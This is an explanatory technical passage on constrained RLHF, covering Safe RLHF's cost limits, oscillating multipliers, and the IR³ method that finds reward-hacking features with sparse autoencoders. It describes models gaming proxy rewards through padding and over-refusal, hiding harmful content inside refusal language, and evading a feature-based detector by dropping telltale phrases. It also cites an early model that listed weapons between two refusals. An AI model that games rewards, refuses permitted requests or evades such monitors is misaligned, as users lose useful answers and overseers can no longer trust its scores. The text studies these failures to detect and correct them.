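A developer could also fix $\lambda$ before training. In the earlier padding example, where the reference policy's odds of padding are 1 to 9 and the padded answer scores 2 points higher, the best policy at $\beta=1$ pads 45% of its answers. Suppose each padded answer has a cost of 1, so that the average cost is the share of padded answers, and the limit is 0.2. The best policy has the same form as before with $r-\lambda c$ in place of $r$, and the odds of padding become $\tfrac19 e^{2-\lambda}$. A multiplier of about 1.19 reduces the share to 20%, so training with that penalty fixed from the start has the same optimum as training under the limit.

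A policy that is optimal under a fixed penalty also solves the constrained problem when the limit is set to that policy's average cost. Suppose that cost is 0.3. If another policy had a higher reward at a cost of 0.3 or less, it would also do better on the penalised objective, so the first policy would not be optimal. The converse, that every limit has a matching penalty, needs conditions, which Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) set out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. The search must range over all probability distributions, and at least one policy must satisfy every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). A matching penalty then exists, and the KL term ensures that only one policy is optimal under it.

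Without the KL term, a fixed penalty can fail even in the padding example. The best policy always pads when the penalty is below 2 and never pads when it is above 2. At exactly 2, every mixture scores the same, so nothing in the objective favours the 20% mixture. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) make the related point in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that fixing the penalties at their ideal final values doesn't guarantee that training reaches the solution.

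A fixed penalty and an adjustable multiplier differ more in practice than in theory. If a new reward model scores the padded answer 4 instead of 3, the fixed penalty of 1.19 lets padding rise to 40%. An adjustable multiplier would rise to 2.19 and hold padding at 20%. The multiplier would also fall to zero if the developer relaxed the limit to 50%, since the original policy already meets that limit.

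KL divergence from the reference model can be either penalised or capped. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the two are equivalent, and they use the cap because it lets them compare alignment methods at the same distance from the reference model. Many developers already adjust the KL coefficient during training, raising it when the divergence passes a target and lowering it otherwise. Moskovitz and colleagues note that this coefficient behaves like a Lagrange multiplier.

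### Finding the limit with gold evaluations

Enforcing a limit is easier than choosing it. Moskovitz and colleagues looked for what they call the proxy point, the level of a proxy reward beyond which increasing it lowers the gold reward. In their case study, they trained GPT-2, a small model that was already old in 2023, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the generated line matched the person's actual line, with some credit for synonyms. The other gave a point if a classifier found the same intent in both lines, such as asking a question or giving information.

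They calculated the gold reward by averaging six other automatic measures, three for word overlap and three for variety. They chose this average because it fell when training pushed either reward too far, and they don't claim it represents human preferences. The experiment therefore shows whether the method works once over-optimisation is present, but not whether people would like the results.

To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and recorded both rewards and the gold score throughout training. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. They then pooled the data from all runs, fitted a surface that predicts the gold score from the two rewards, and used its highest point. That point had an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the peaks for each reward separately.

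The difference arises because the two rewards are correlated. Training a policy only on METEOR also changes its intent score, so the METEOR peak from those runs is the best value only among the score combinations they reached. The best METEOR value may be different at other intent scores. In tests, limits from the joint surface worked better than limits from the separate peaks. By the same logic, a developer who adds or replaces a reward model would have to find the proxy points again.

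The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to its initial model while requiring both rewards to equal their proxy points. Its multipliers can turn negative, so it can push a reward down as well as up. A version that required the rewards only to reach their proxy points did nearly as well, though its intent score kept rising past the target. Both beat ordinary PPO with fixed reward weights, which had the same budget of ten preliminary runs for tuning. When training ran three times as long, the version with exact targets was also more stable than PPO.

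A third version maximised the two rewards while preventing either from exceeding its proxy point, and it did worse than the other two versions. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, because the objective pushes up the same quantities that the limits hold down. The constrained method in *IR³* avoids this conflict because it caps one part of the reward and maximises another.

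The results were sensitive to the limits. Setting the targets 10% too low made the gold score rise faster at first but level off lower. Setting them 10% too high pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful and lowered the gold score. This leaves little room for error when estimating a proxy point from human ratings. A variant that needed less compute searched for the limits during a single run of double length, checking the gold score each time it reached a new pair of targets. It performed well, but in one example it settled on a pair that was only locally optimal. Few pairs of targets were reachable, so the starting guesses may already have been decent. Every variant needs some access to the gold reward, which for a real product means pausing training to ask people for ratings.

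Dai and colleagues tried the approach at a larger scale, as a baseline for behaviour-supported policy optimisation. The limit kept the proxy reward near the threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Many policies have the same average proxy reward, and training can drift from one to another, for instance by replacing good answers with padded ones that score equally well. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to choose a threshold. They also found the training unstable, as Moskovitz and colleagues had.

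### Safe RLHF: separate models for helpfulness and harm

The best-known use of a multiplier in RLHF is to limit harmful content, as in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). The paper first changed how people label data. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, detailed advice follows the instruction better but a refusal is safer, so raters who have to pick one winner must decide for themselves how to weigh the two. Crowdworkers instead marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between raters was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

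The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which needs something extra, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point against which to set a limit. Dai and colleagues solve this with the safe and unsafe labels. They treat each response as if a rater had compared it with an imaginary response exactly on the border of harm, which has a cost of zero. The probability that a response is harmful is then

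$$P(\text{harmful})=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big),$$

where $C$ is the cost model's score and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Positive costs mean that harm is more likely than not.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Safe RLHF limits the average cost. It applies the multiplier update to $\ln\lambda$, which keeps the multiplier positive. It also divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so a large multiplier shifts the balance between reward and cost without making the updates very large. At a multiplier of 3, the reward gets a quarter of the weight and the cost gets three quarters.

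The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters, and ran the process three times. Each round used new labels and newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round, the researchers also wrote prompts by hand to attack the latest model, and added the successful ones to the prompt set. To compare the rounds, they trained another reward model and cost model on data from all three and used them to score every policy.

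| Round | Limit on average cost | Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | Change in the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.6% | Clear shift towards lower cost |
| 2 | −3 | 84.5% | Fewer harmful responses |
| 3 | −3 | 85.9% | Higher reward, with most responses still harmless |

Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In pairwise comparisons, human judges put the final model ahead of Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. Under the usual Elo formula, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 points on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness. The evaluation prompts came partly from the safety categories and the researchers' own attacks, so the helpfulness gain may not carry over fully to everyday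 requests.

Three rounds of new data would have improved the results of most training methods, so these gains don't measure the value of the multiplier. To measure it, Dai and colleagues trained policies on $R-\nu C$, the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, with seven weights $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did in GPT-4's evaluations. At an exact optimum, some fixed weight should perform as well as the adjustable multiplier. The advantage may therefore come from adjusting the multiplier during training, though a finer grid of weights might have narrowed the gap.

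*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for the resources it needs to train a reward model, a cost model and the policy. The paper instead builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning step.

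### What a limit on the average allows

Suppose again that the limit is 0.2. One policy has a measured value of 0.2 on every response, while another has 0 on 90% of responses and 2.0 on the other 10%. Both meet the limit, and the multiplier update treats them alike because it uses only the average. The second policy is merely irritating in one answer out of ten if the value measures padding, but nobody should release it if the value measures harm.

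Negative costs make this worse, because very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Under Safe RLHF's limit of −3, 80% of a policy's responses could have a cost of −5 and the other 20% a cost of +5. The average would be exactly −3, even though a fifth of the responses were clearly harmful. A limit of zero allows even more harmful responses. Alpaca-7B's responses fell almost evenly on either side of zero before any safety training, which may be why the later rounds used a stricter limit. The final model gave few harmful responses to the evaluation prompts, so little of this offsetting happened there.

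Training can even concentrate violations on certain prompts. At a given multiplier $\lambda$, a violation improves the training objective whenever its extra reward exceeds $\lambda$ times its extra cost. The policy therefore learns to use the violations the limit allows on the prompts where they earn the most proxy reward, and the reward model will be badly wrong on some of those prompts.

One remedy is to limit the share of responses above some cost. The developer replaces each response's cost with 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, then applies the same update. In the first example, a 2% limit on responses with a cost above 1.0 would exclude the second policy. But rare events are hard to measure. If exactly 2% of a policy's responses exceed the threshold, a batch of 64 contains none of them about 27% of the time, so the multiplier's updates are noisy. Averaging over several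 batches reduces the noise but makes the multiplier even slower to adjust.

Training estimates the average from a sample, so a policy can meet the limit on the sampled responses and still exceed it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and builds on that method with constraints meant to hold with high confidence.

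Ordinary multiplier methods let the policy break the limit for a while during training, as happened in the first three steps of the worked example. This matters when people interact with the model during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints, including the slightly altered copies used to find out which changes people prefer, and shows that they all do with high probability. For a developer who trains offline against a reward model, temporary violations matter much less than how the final model behaves.

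### Oscillation and the final model

For the textbook version of these alternating updates, the standard guarantee covers the average of all the policies and multipliers produced during training, not the final model. Individual policies may keep circling the solution, and training could end at any point in that cycle.

Li and colleagues show this with a simplified problem. Let $x$ be the amount by which a policy exceeds a required level of some good quality, and $y$ the amount by which the multiplier exceeds its correct value. The solution is $x=y=0$. When the multiplier is too high, the policy raises $x$, and when $x$ is positive, the multiplier falls:

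$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\alpha x.$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5 and simultaneous updates, the pair moves from $x=1$, $y=0$ to $(1,-0.5)$ and then $(0.75,-1)$. Each step multiplies its distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, about 1.12 here, so after ten steps it is about three times as far away as at the start. A smaller step size slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

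Real training is less extreme than this. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference and damps the motion, though Li and colleagues say that even then, standard methods generally give guarantees only for the average. Moskovitz and colleagues saw the multipliers and both rewards swing back and forth throughout one run of their version that maximised the rewards under a ceiling. They expect the swings to be worst for limits in the middle of a reward's range, where proxy points tend to lie. They also warn that averaging a plot over several runs can hide the swings, because the peaks of one run cancel the troughs of another.

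Using the average policy is a poor solution for a language model. It means keeping many checkpoints and picking one at random for each conversation, and the checkpoints saved while the measured quantity was above the limit would still break it.

It helps to squash the multipliers into a fixed range and update them with little momentum, as Moskovitz and colleagues did, because momentum kept a multiplier high long after the policy had met its limit. They also measured violations from the rewards the policy actually received, because the network that predicts future reward is unreliable early in training. Training the policy almost to completion before each change in the multiplier removes most of the oscillation, but it takes a lot of compute, and with a neural network each of those runs still reaches only an approximate solution.

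Li and colleagues propose an optimistic method. In each round, it predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading, then uses those predictions to update both from their current values. In the simplified problem above, adding this prediction with the same step size brings the pair to about 0.13 from the solution after ten steps, compared with three for the plain updates. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the best one if the search covers all probability distributions, Slater's condition holds, rewards are bounded, and the reference policy gives every response at least a fixed minimum probability. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the estimation errors and on how well the network can represent the ideal policy, which is hard to know in advance.

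Safe RLHF also simplifies each conversation to a single question and answer, although people often continue talking to a model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two algorithms that handle interactions of any length, learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model, and provably converge at a known rate. The proofs rely on idealised settings, so a developer would still need to watch the multiplier and the measured cost, and to test the checkpoint that users will get.

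### The limit applies to a learned score

If the cost comes from a trained model, the policy can learn to exploit that model's errors too. A high multiplier makes this more likely, because training then puts most of its weight on lowering the cost score. In Safe RLHF, the cost models of the second and third rounds got about one safety label in seven wrong, and they ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness correctly only about three quarters of the time.

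Asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model said it couldn't answer, discussed concealed knives and semiautomatic guns, and then refused again. Dai and colleagues found several such replies and regard them as a stage on the way to a model that is both safe and helpful. But if a cost model gives too much credit for the language of refusal, a policy could lower its measured cost by adding refusals around harmful content. Conversely, if the cost model scores harmless questions about weapons or drugs as dangerous, the policy can achieve a low average cost and meet its limit by refusing them.

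Dai and colleagues reduced these risks by collecting new labels from a team of 70 crowdworkers in every round and by having people judge the final responses. The independent human judgement is the best evidence that the policy had become less harmful and hadn't just learned to exploit errors in the cost model. But it is expensive and covers only what the labels describe. Their cost model was trained on labels for 14 categories of harm, none of which includes padding or flattery, so a limit on its score does not discourage either.

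## Finding the reward features that drive the hacking

Safe RLHF could limit harm because crowdworkers had labelled responses for harmfulness. Most reward hacks have no cost model, and the developer may not know what to measure. Beigi and colleagues try to work this out from the trained model. They reconstruct a reward that would explain how RLHF changed the model's answers, split it into features, and flag the features that add an unusually large amount to the scores of known hacked responses. All four of their repairs act on the flagged features.

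### Reconstructing the reward from two models

The reconstruction uses responses from the fine-tuned model before RLHF (the baseline) and after it (the aligned model). The method doesn't need the original reward model or any training records, so an outside auditor could use it if the developer gave access to both models.

It runs the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty backwards. If the aligned model $\pi_E$ is the optimal policy for a reward $r$, with the baseline $\pi_0$ as its reference, then

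$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Responses must have had a high reward if RLHF made them more common and a low one if it made them rarer. However, nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response.

Beigi and colleagues get around this with a recognition task. For each prompt, they draw one response from the aligned model and $K=4$ from the baseline, and train a new network to pick out the aligned model's response. The network gives each of the five responses a score $R$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

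$$P(i)=\frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{4}\exp R(x,y_j)}.$$

If the right response scores 2 points higher than each of the four others, the network gives it a 65% probability, compared with 20% for a random guess.

To see why $Z(x)$ drops out, suppose that response $y_i$ came from the aligned model. The probability of drawing these five responses is $\pi_E(y_i\mid x)$ times the baseline probabilities of the other four. Replacing $\pi_E(y_i\mid x)$ with $\pi_0(y_i\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}/Z(x)$ gives

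$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\ \prod_{j=0}^{4}\pi_0(y_j\mid x).$$

The product and $Z(x)$ are the same whichever response came from the aligned model. Bayes' rule divides this expression by its sum over the five possibilities, so both cancel and only the exponentials of $r/\beta$ remain. An optimal network's scores therefore equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt.

### What the responses leave undetermined

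In the earlier padding example, the plain answer scored 1 and the padded one 3, and training at $\beta=1$ raised padding from 10% to 45%. The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is then −0.49 for the plain answer and 1.51 for the padded one. The difference between these values matches the 2-point difference in reward, but the original scores are lost because the constant shifts both values equally. At $\beta=2$, the same reward model would give a reconstructed difference of only 1 point, because the rewards are divided by $\beta$.

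Beigi and colleagues prove that the task determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Their definition of the aligned model includes $\beta$, but their proof leaves it out, so the scale is also unknown unless the auditor knows $\beta$. A larger scale wouldn't change which of two answers to a prompt scores higher. Comparing scores across prompts is riskier, because the network could add 5 points to every answer to a medical question without doing worse at its task.

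The derivation also assumes that RLHF reached the optimum, which real training rarely does. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards could explain the same behaviour and say they only need one that explains it faithfully. But if the baseline already had a bad habit and RLHF did not change it, the habit gets no reconstructed reward. For example, if a model learned to flatter users during supervised fine-tuning and flattered them just as often after RLHF, the reconstructed reward would not reveal the flattery.

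### How closely the reconstruction matches

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B separately against five existing reward models and compared each reward model with its reconstruction. They then trained a new policy from the baseline on each reconstructed reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original aligned model.

| Original reward model | Spearman correlation | Agreement on pairs | Overlap in top 10% | New policy's win rate |
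|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

The Spearman correlation compares rankings and is 1 when two rewards put all responses in the same order. Only UltraRM reaches the minimum of 0.89 that the paper's introduction gives for every configuration, though the other correlations are still high. The introduction also puts all win rates within two points of 50%, which isn't true for RM-Safe or ArmoRM. The overlap among the top-scoring tenth of responses is the most useful result for this purpose, because hacked responses tend to score that high.

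The new policies are better evidence than the correlations, since a small error in the reward can matter a lot once training exploits it. The baseline won 18.2% of comparisons with the aligned model and scored an average of 2.15 on the original reward model. The policy trained on the reconstructed reward won 48.1% and scored 4.41, against the aligned model's 4.55, so it recovered about 94% of the gain in score. Fine-tuning the baseline directly on the aligned model's answers did worse, with a win rate of 38.5%. DPO did slightly better than the reconstructed reward, at 49.6%, but it doesn't produce a separate reward network to analyse.

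Beigi and colleagues also cite the small KL divergence between the new policy and the aligned model, 0.024 nats, but this looks less impressive given that the baseline's is only 0.046. If 0.046 nats were the divergence over whole responses, the baseline and the aligned model could differ on at most about 15% of their probability, and the baseline should have won at least 35% of the comparisons. The divergences are probably averages per token, in which case whole responses differ far more. The appendix also gives what seems to be the same divergence as 0.021 in one table and 0.21 in another.

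The method needs a fair amount of data. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of responses to 0.89 with 50,000, then stopped improving. A reward network of about 100 million parameters was large enough. Increasing the number of baseline responses from 4 to 16 raised the correlation by only 0.01 and nearly quadrupled the training time. The results were similar with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

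The "ground truth" in these tests is another reward model, which is the right target for checking whether the method recovers what the policy was trained on, but a high correlation with it doesn't mean agreement with people. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open reward model on 160,800 pairs of responses from a preference dataset. The reward model scored the response that people had rejected above the one they had chosen in 26% of pairs, even though the dataset was part of its training data. Some of those human labels were probably noise, since GPT-4 agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training on the dataset.

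As a rough illustration, suppose a reward model agrees with people on 74% of pairs and a reconstruction agrees with the reward model on 86%. If the errors are independent, the reconstruction agrees with people on about 67%. This lower agreement with people isn't a defect here, because the next steps need to find the reward model's mistakes.

### Turning the score into a list of contributions

Just before its final layer, the reward network represents each response as a list of numbers, $h$. The final layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the score. Any way of writing $h$ as a sum of parts therefore also splits the score into parts.

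Beigi and colleagues find the parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, keeps the $k$ strongest and sets the rest to zero, a design called TopK. Its decoder gives each feature $i$ a fixed direction $d_i$ and adds up the directions in proportion to the strengths $f_i$. If $w$ holds the weights of the final layer, the approximate score is

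$$\widehat R(x,y)=\sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,y)+C,\qquad \omega_i=w^{\top}d_i.$$

Suppose a feature for restating earlier points has a weight $\omega_i$ of 0.4. A response in which its strength is 1.5 gets 0.6 points from restatement. A typical autoencoder of this kind learns only to rebuild $h$ accurately. This one also pays a penalty for any error in the score,

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\big(w^{\top}h-w^{\top}\hat h\big)^2,$$

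where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt list. The extra term makes the autoencoder concentrate on the parts of $h$ that affect the reward. Whatever it still fails to rebuild is missing from the list of contributions, and Beigi and colleagues do not report how large that error was. They also don't report the size of the dictionary or the number of features kept for each response.

Each feature's weight has the same sign and size in every answer. A warning to see a doctor may be sensible in an answer about chest pain and padding in an answer about stretching, but the two warnings can get different weights only if the autoencoder has learned separate features for them.

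Developers who have the original reward model can skip the reconstruction. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the reward model's activations to find features that differ between hacked and normal reasoning steps. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so its scores can be traced to a small number of features. Both avoid the errors that reconstruction introduces, but they require the reward model, which an outside auditor may not have.

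### The hacking index

The next step uses the 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack. For each feature, Beigi and colleagues calculate its average contribution to the scores of these responses, $\bar H_i$. A high average isn't enough, because features for relevance or correctness add to the score of nearly every response. They therefore compare it with the feature's mean contribution $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over all the responses used to train the autoencoder:

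$$H_i=\frac{\bar H_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A feature counts as a hacking feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and the index $H_i$ is above 2. Two invented features show the difference:

| Feature | Average on hacked responses | Average overall | Standard deviation | Index | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | No |
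| Restates earlier points | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.67 | Yes |

Restatement adds less to the hacked responses than answering the question does, but it adds much more than usual.

The threshold of 2 is harder to pass for common features than for rare ones. If a feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and occurs in 1% of all responses, it passes once it occurs in about 21% of the hacked ones. If it occurs in more than 20% of all responses, it can't pass even when every hacked response contains it, because its standard deviation is too large. Real features vary in strength, so the cut-off is less sharp. But the index could still miss a hack that has spread through much of the model's output, because the hacked responses count towards the mean and standard deviation. Measuring both on baseline responses alone would reduce this problem.

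The index can also pick up the subject of the prompts. If most of the hacked examples for over-refusal are answers to questions about weapons, features for weapons will have a high index even if they have nothing to do with refusing. Subtracting them does little harm when ranking answers to the same question, since they add about the same amount to each, but it distorts comparisons between prompts. Comparing hacked and normal answers to the same prompts would avoid this problem.

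To check that the flagged features didn't arise by chance, Beigi and colleagues draw 1,000 random sets of responses, each as large as the hacked set, and count how often a random set gives an index as high as the observed one. They then correct for testing many features at once. But with 100 examples, an index of 2 is about 20 standard errors above the mean, so chance would rarely produce one that high anyway. A feature that represents the prompts' subject would pass easily, because it really is more common in the hacked set.

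This procedure flagged 22 features for padding and 19 for over-refusal. GPT-4o labelled each one from the 100 passages that activated it most strongly, and the researchers grouped similar labels. The padding features were wordy elaboration (8), repetition (6), unnecessary caveats (5) and list-like filler (3). The over-refusal features were refusal templates (7), hedging and deference (7) and safety phrases (5). The groups are plausible, and nobody had to specify them in advance. However, all the passages came from the hacked responses, so the labelling could not show whether a feature for caveats, for example, also responds to necessary warnings in good answers.

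### Clean reward and hacking reward

A response's hacking reward is the sum of the contributions from the flagged features, and its clean reward is the sum from the remaining features. Suppose a user asks how to reset a router and the model produces three answers. The direct answer gives the correct steps in a few lines. The padded answer restates the question and adds general remarks about home networks. The thorough answer gives the steps, explains what to do if they fail, and repeats itself a little.

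| Answer | Clean reward | Hacking reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Padded | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Thorough, partly padded | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The padded answer has the highest total, by 0.1 points, but the lowest clean reward. The thorough answer has the highest clean reward.

Beigi and colleagues include the constant $C$ in the hacking reward. This doesn't change the order of the three answers, because $C$ adds the same amount to each, but it does affect whether an answer exceeds a fixed limit on the hacking reward. If $C$ were 1, the direct answer would have a hacking reward of 1.2 despite containing almost no padding.

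### Detecting hacked responses

If the flagged features are the right ones, hacked responses should have a larger hacking reward than normal ones. Beigi and colleagues tested this on labelled responses, using the absolute size of the hacking reward as the detection score. They compared it with the proxy reward and with simple rules such as length. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

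| Setting | Proxy reward, AUROC | Simple rule, AUROC | Hacking reward, AUROC | Hacking reward, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Over-refusal | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The hacking reward did best in all three settings, though its lead over length in detecting padding was fairly small, 0.88 to 0.79. Labelled examples of each hack had determined which features it counted, an advantage the other scores lacked. A fairer comparison would have included an ordinary text classifier trained on the same few hundred examples.

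The abstract claims that the method "identifies hacking features with >90% precision". Precision is the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged, so calculating it for features requires an independent list of the true hacking features, and no such list exists. The introduction makes the same claim about detecting hacked responses, where precision does make sense, but no result in the paper supports it directly. The closest evidence is the AUPRC in the last column of the table, which roughly averages precision over all possible detection thresholds and lies between 0.78 and 0.84. A strict threshold might well have a precision above 90%, but it would miss many of the hacks, and the paper doesn't report how many.

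Precision also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hacked responses and wrongly flags 15% of normal ones, which is about what an AUROC of 0.9 allows. If half the responses are hacked, 84% of its flags are correct, but that falls to 22% if only 5% of responses are hacked. An auditor searching ordinary conversations for a rare hack would have to read many false alarms, even with a detector as good as the one in the paper.

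### How reliable are the features?

The diagnosis depends on the autoencoder finding real components of the reward. Most research on whether autoencoders find real components has studied ones trained on language models instead of reward networks, so the numbers may not carry over exactly. But the weaknesses found in that research are general to the method, and several apply directly to how IR³ uses it.

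One weakness of sparse autoencoders is that they can learn different features from different random starting points. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds, and the TopK design, which IR³ uses, was less consistent than an older one. By contrast, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across seeds for an autoencoder with only 15 features. The IR³ dictionary is probably far larger than that, since it is much larger than its input and the reward network is 2,048 units wide.

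A larger study suggests that the inconsistency may do less damage than the 30% figure implies. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. Roughly 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Removing these unstable features did little harm to the autoencoder's accuracy or the language model's predictions. Longer training reduced their share only to about 8%. As a group, they covered much the same region of the activations in every run, but each run divided that region differently.

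IR³ adds the flagged features together, so it might not matter much if different runs divide a behaviour differently. If one run represents repetition with two features and another with five, the total could be about the same, as long as all of them are flagged. But the index tests each feature separately, and some of the five might fall below the threshold. Beigi and colleagues repeated the reward reconstruction with three random seeds but don't report doing the same for the hacking features. The simplest test would be to retrain the autoencoder and check whether each response keeps about the same hacking reward. To make features more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled them from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and built an autoencoder that was more stable and nearly as accurate.

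Consistent features could still be the wrong ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many each type of autoencoder found. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and three other types found 7–9%, although all four types reconstructed the activations about equally well. They mostly missed the rare features. A hack that appears in a small fraction of responses could therefore be missing from the dictionary, in which case no number of labelled examples would reveal it.

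Two further results show why the number of features kept per response, $k$, needs to be chosen carefully. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that a poorly chosen $k$ leads the autoencoder to learn incorrect features, and that simple correlations between the true features are enough to cause this. Reward features are often correlated, since thorough answers also tend to be long. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared two TopK autoencoders on artificial data. With a good setting, 2 of 22 features that looked like near-perfect matches for true ones never activated when the true feature was present alone, compared with 17 of 22 with a deliberately bad setting.

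Sensible labels aren't much reassurance either. Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders in which some components stayed at or near random values throughout training. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on a standard automatic test of how well human-readable descriptions fit the features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues got high scores on a similar test even from an untrained GPT-2 model. The neat groups that GPT-4o found among the hacking features are therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder split the reward correctly. The detection results are better evidence, because they show that the sum of the flagged features is related to hacking.

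### Surface cues and real quality

Choosing features by comparing two groups of text introduces errors. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning features by comparing text with and without reasoning. They ranked features by the difference in average activation between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, which is very close to the hacking index. They then took a few words that strongly activated each feature and inserted them into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model and dataset. A language model wrote new counterexamples for the remaining features, and none of them held up as a reliable sign of reasoning.

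Ma and colleagues' explanation is that an autoencoder limited to a few features per text will favour whatever takes the fewest features to represent. A word such as "wait" needs one feature, while the different ways of reasoning through a problem would need many. This preference may even help with padding and over-refusal, since stock phrases are a large part of the problem. It is more worrying for sycophancy or invented reasoning, which have no fixed wording. The flagged features might then detect only a phrase that often accompanies the hack, and a policy could learn to avoid that phrase while still hacking.

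A flagged feature may also reflect real quality. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. Some features separated the two groups well, but much of the difference was whether the solution was complete. A box around the final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. A simple classifier based on word counts separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.75 on new examples, and one that used only length and two signs of completeness reached about 0.70, though with a wide margin of error. The study is small and uses single runs, but padded answers differ from others in similar ways. They are longer and more likely to cover every part of the question, so a feature for completeness could easily end up on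 the list of hacking features.

In the router example, suppose 0.6 points of the thorough answer's clean reward come from a feature for numbered steps. Many padded answers also contain lists, so the index flags this feature by mistake. The thorough answer's clean reward falls to 2.4 and its hacking reward rises to 1.1, so the direct answer ranks first with 2.6. The repair would then teach the model to leave out the steps that a user with a faulty router needs.

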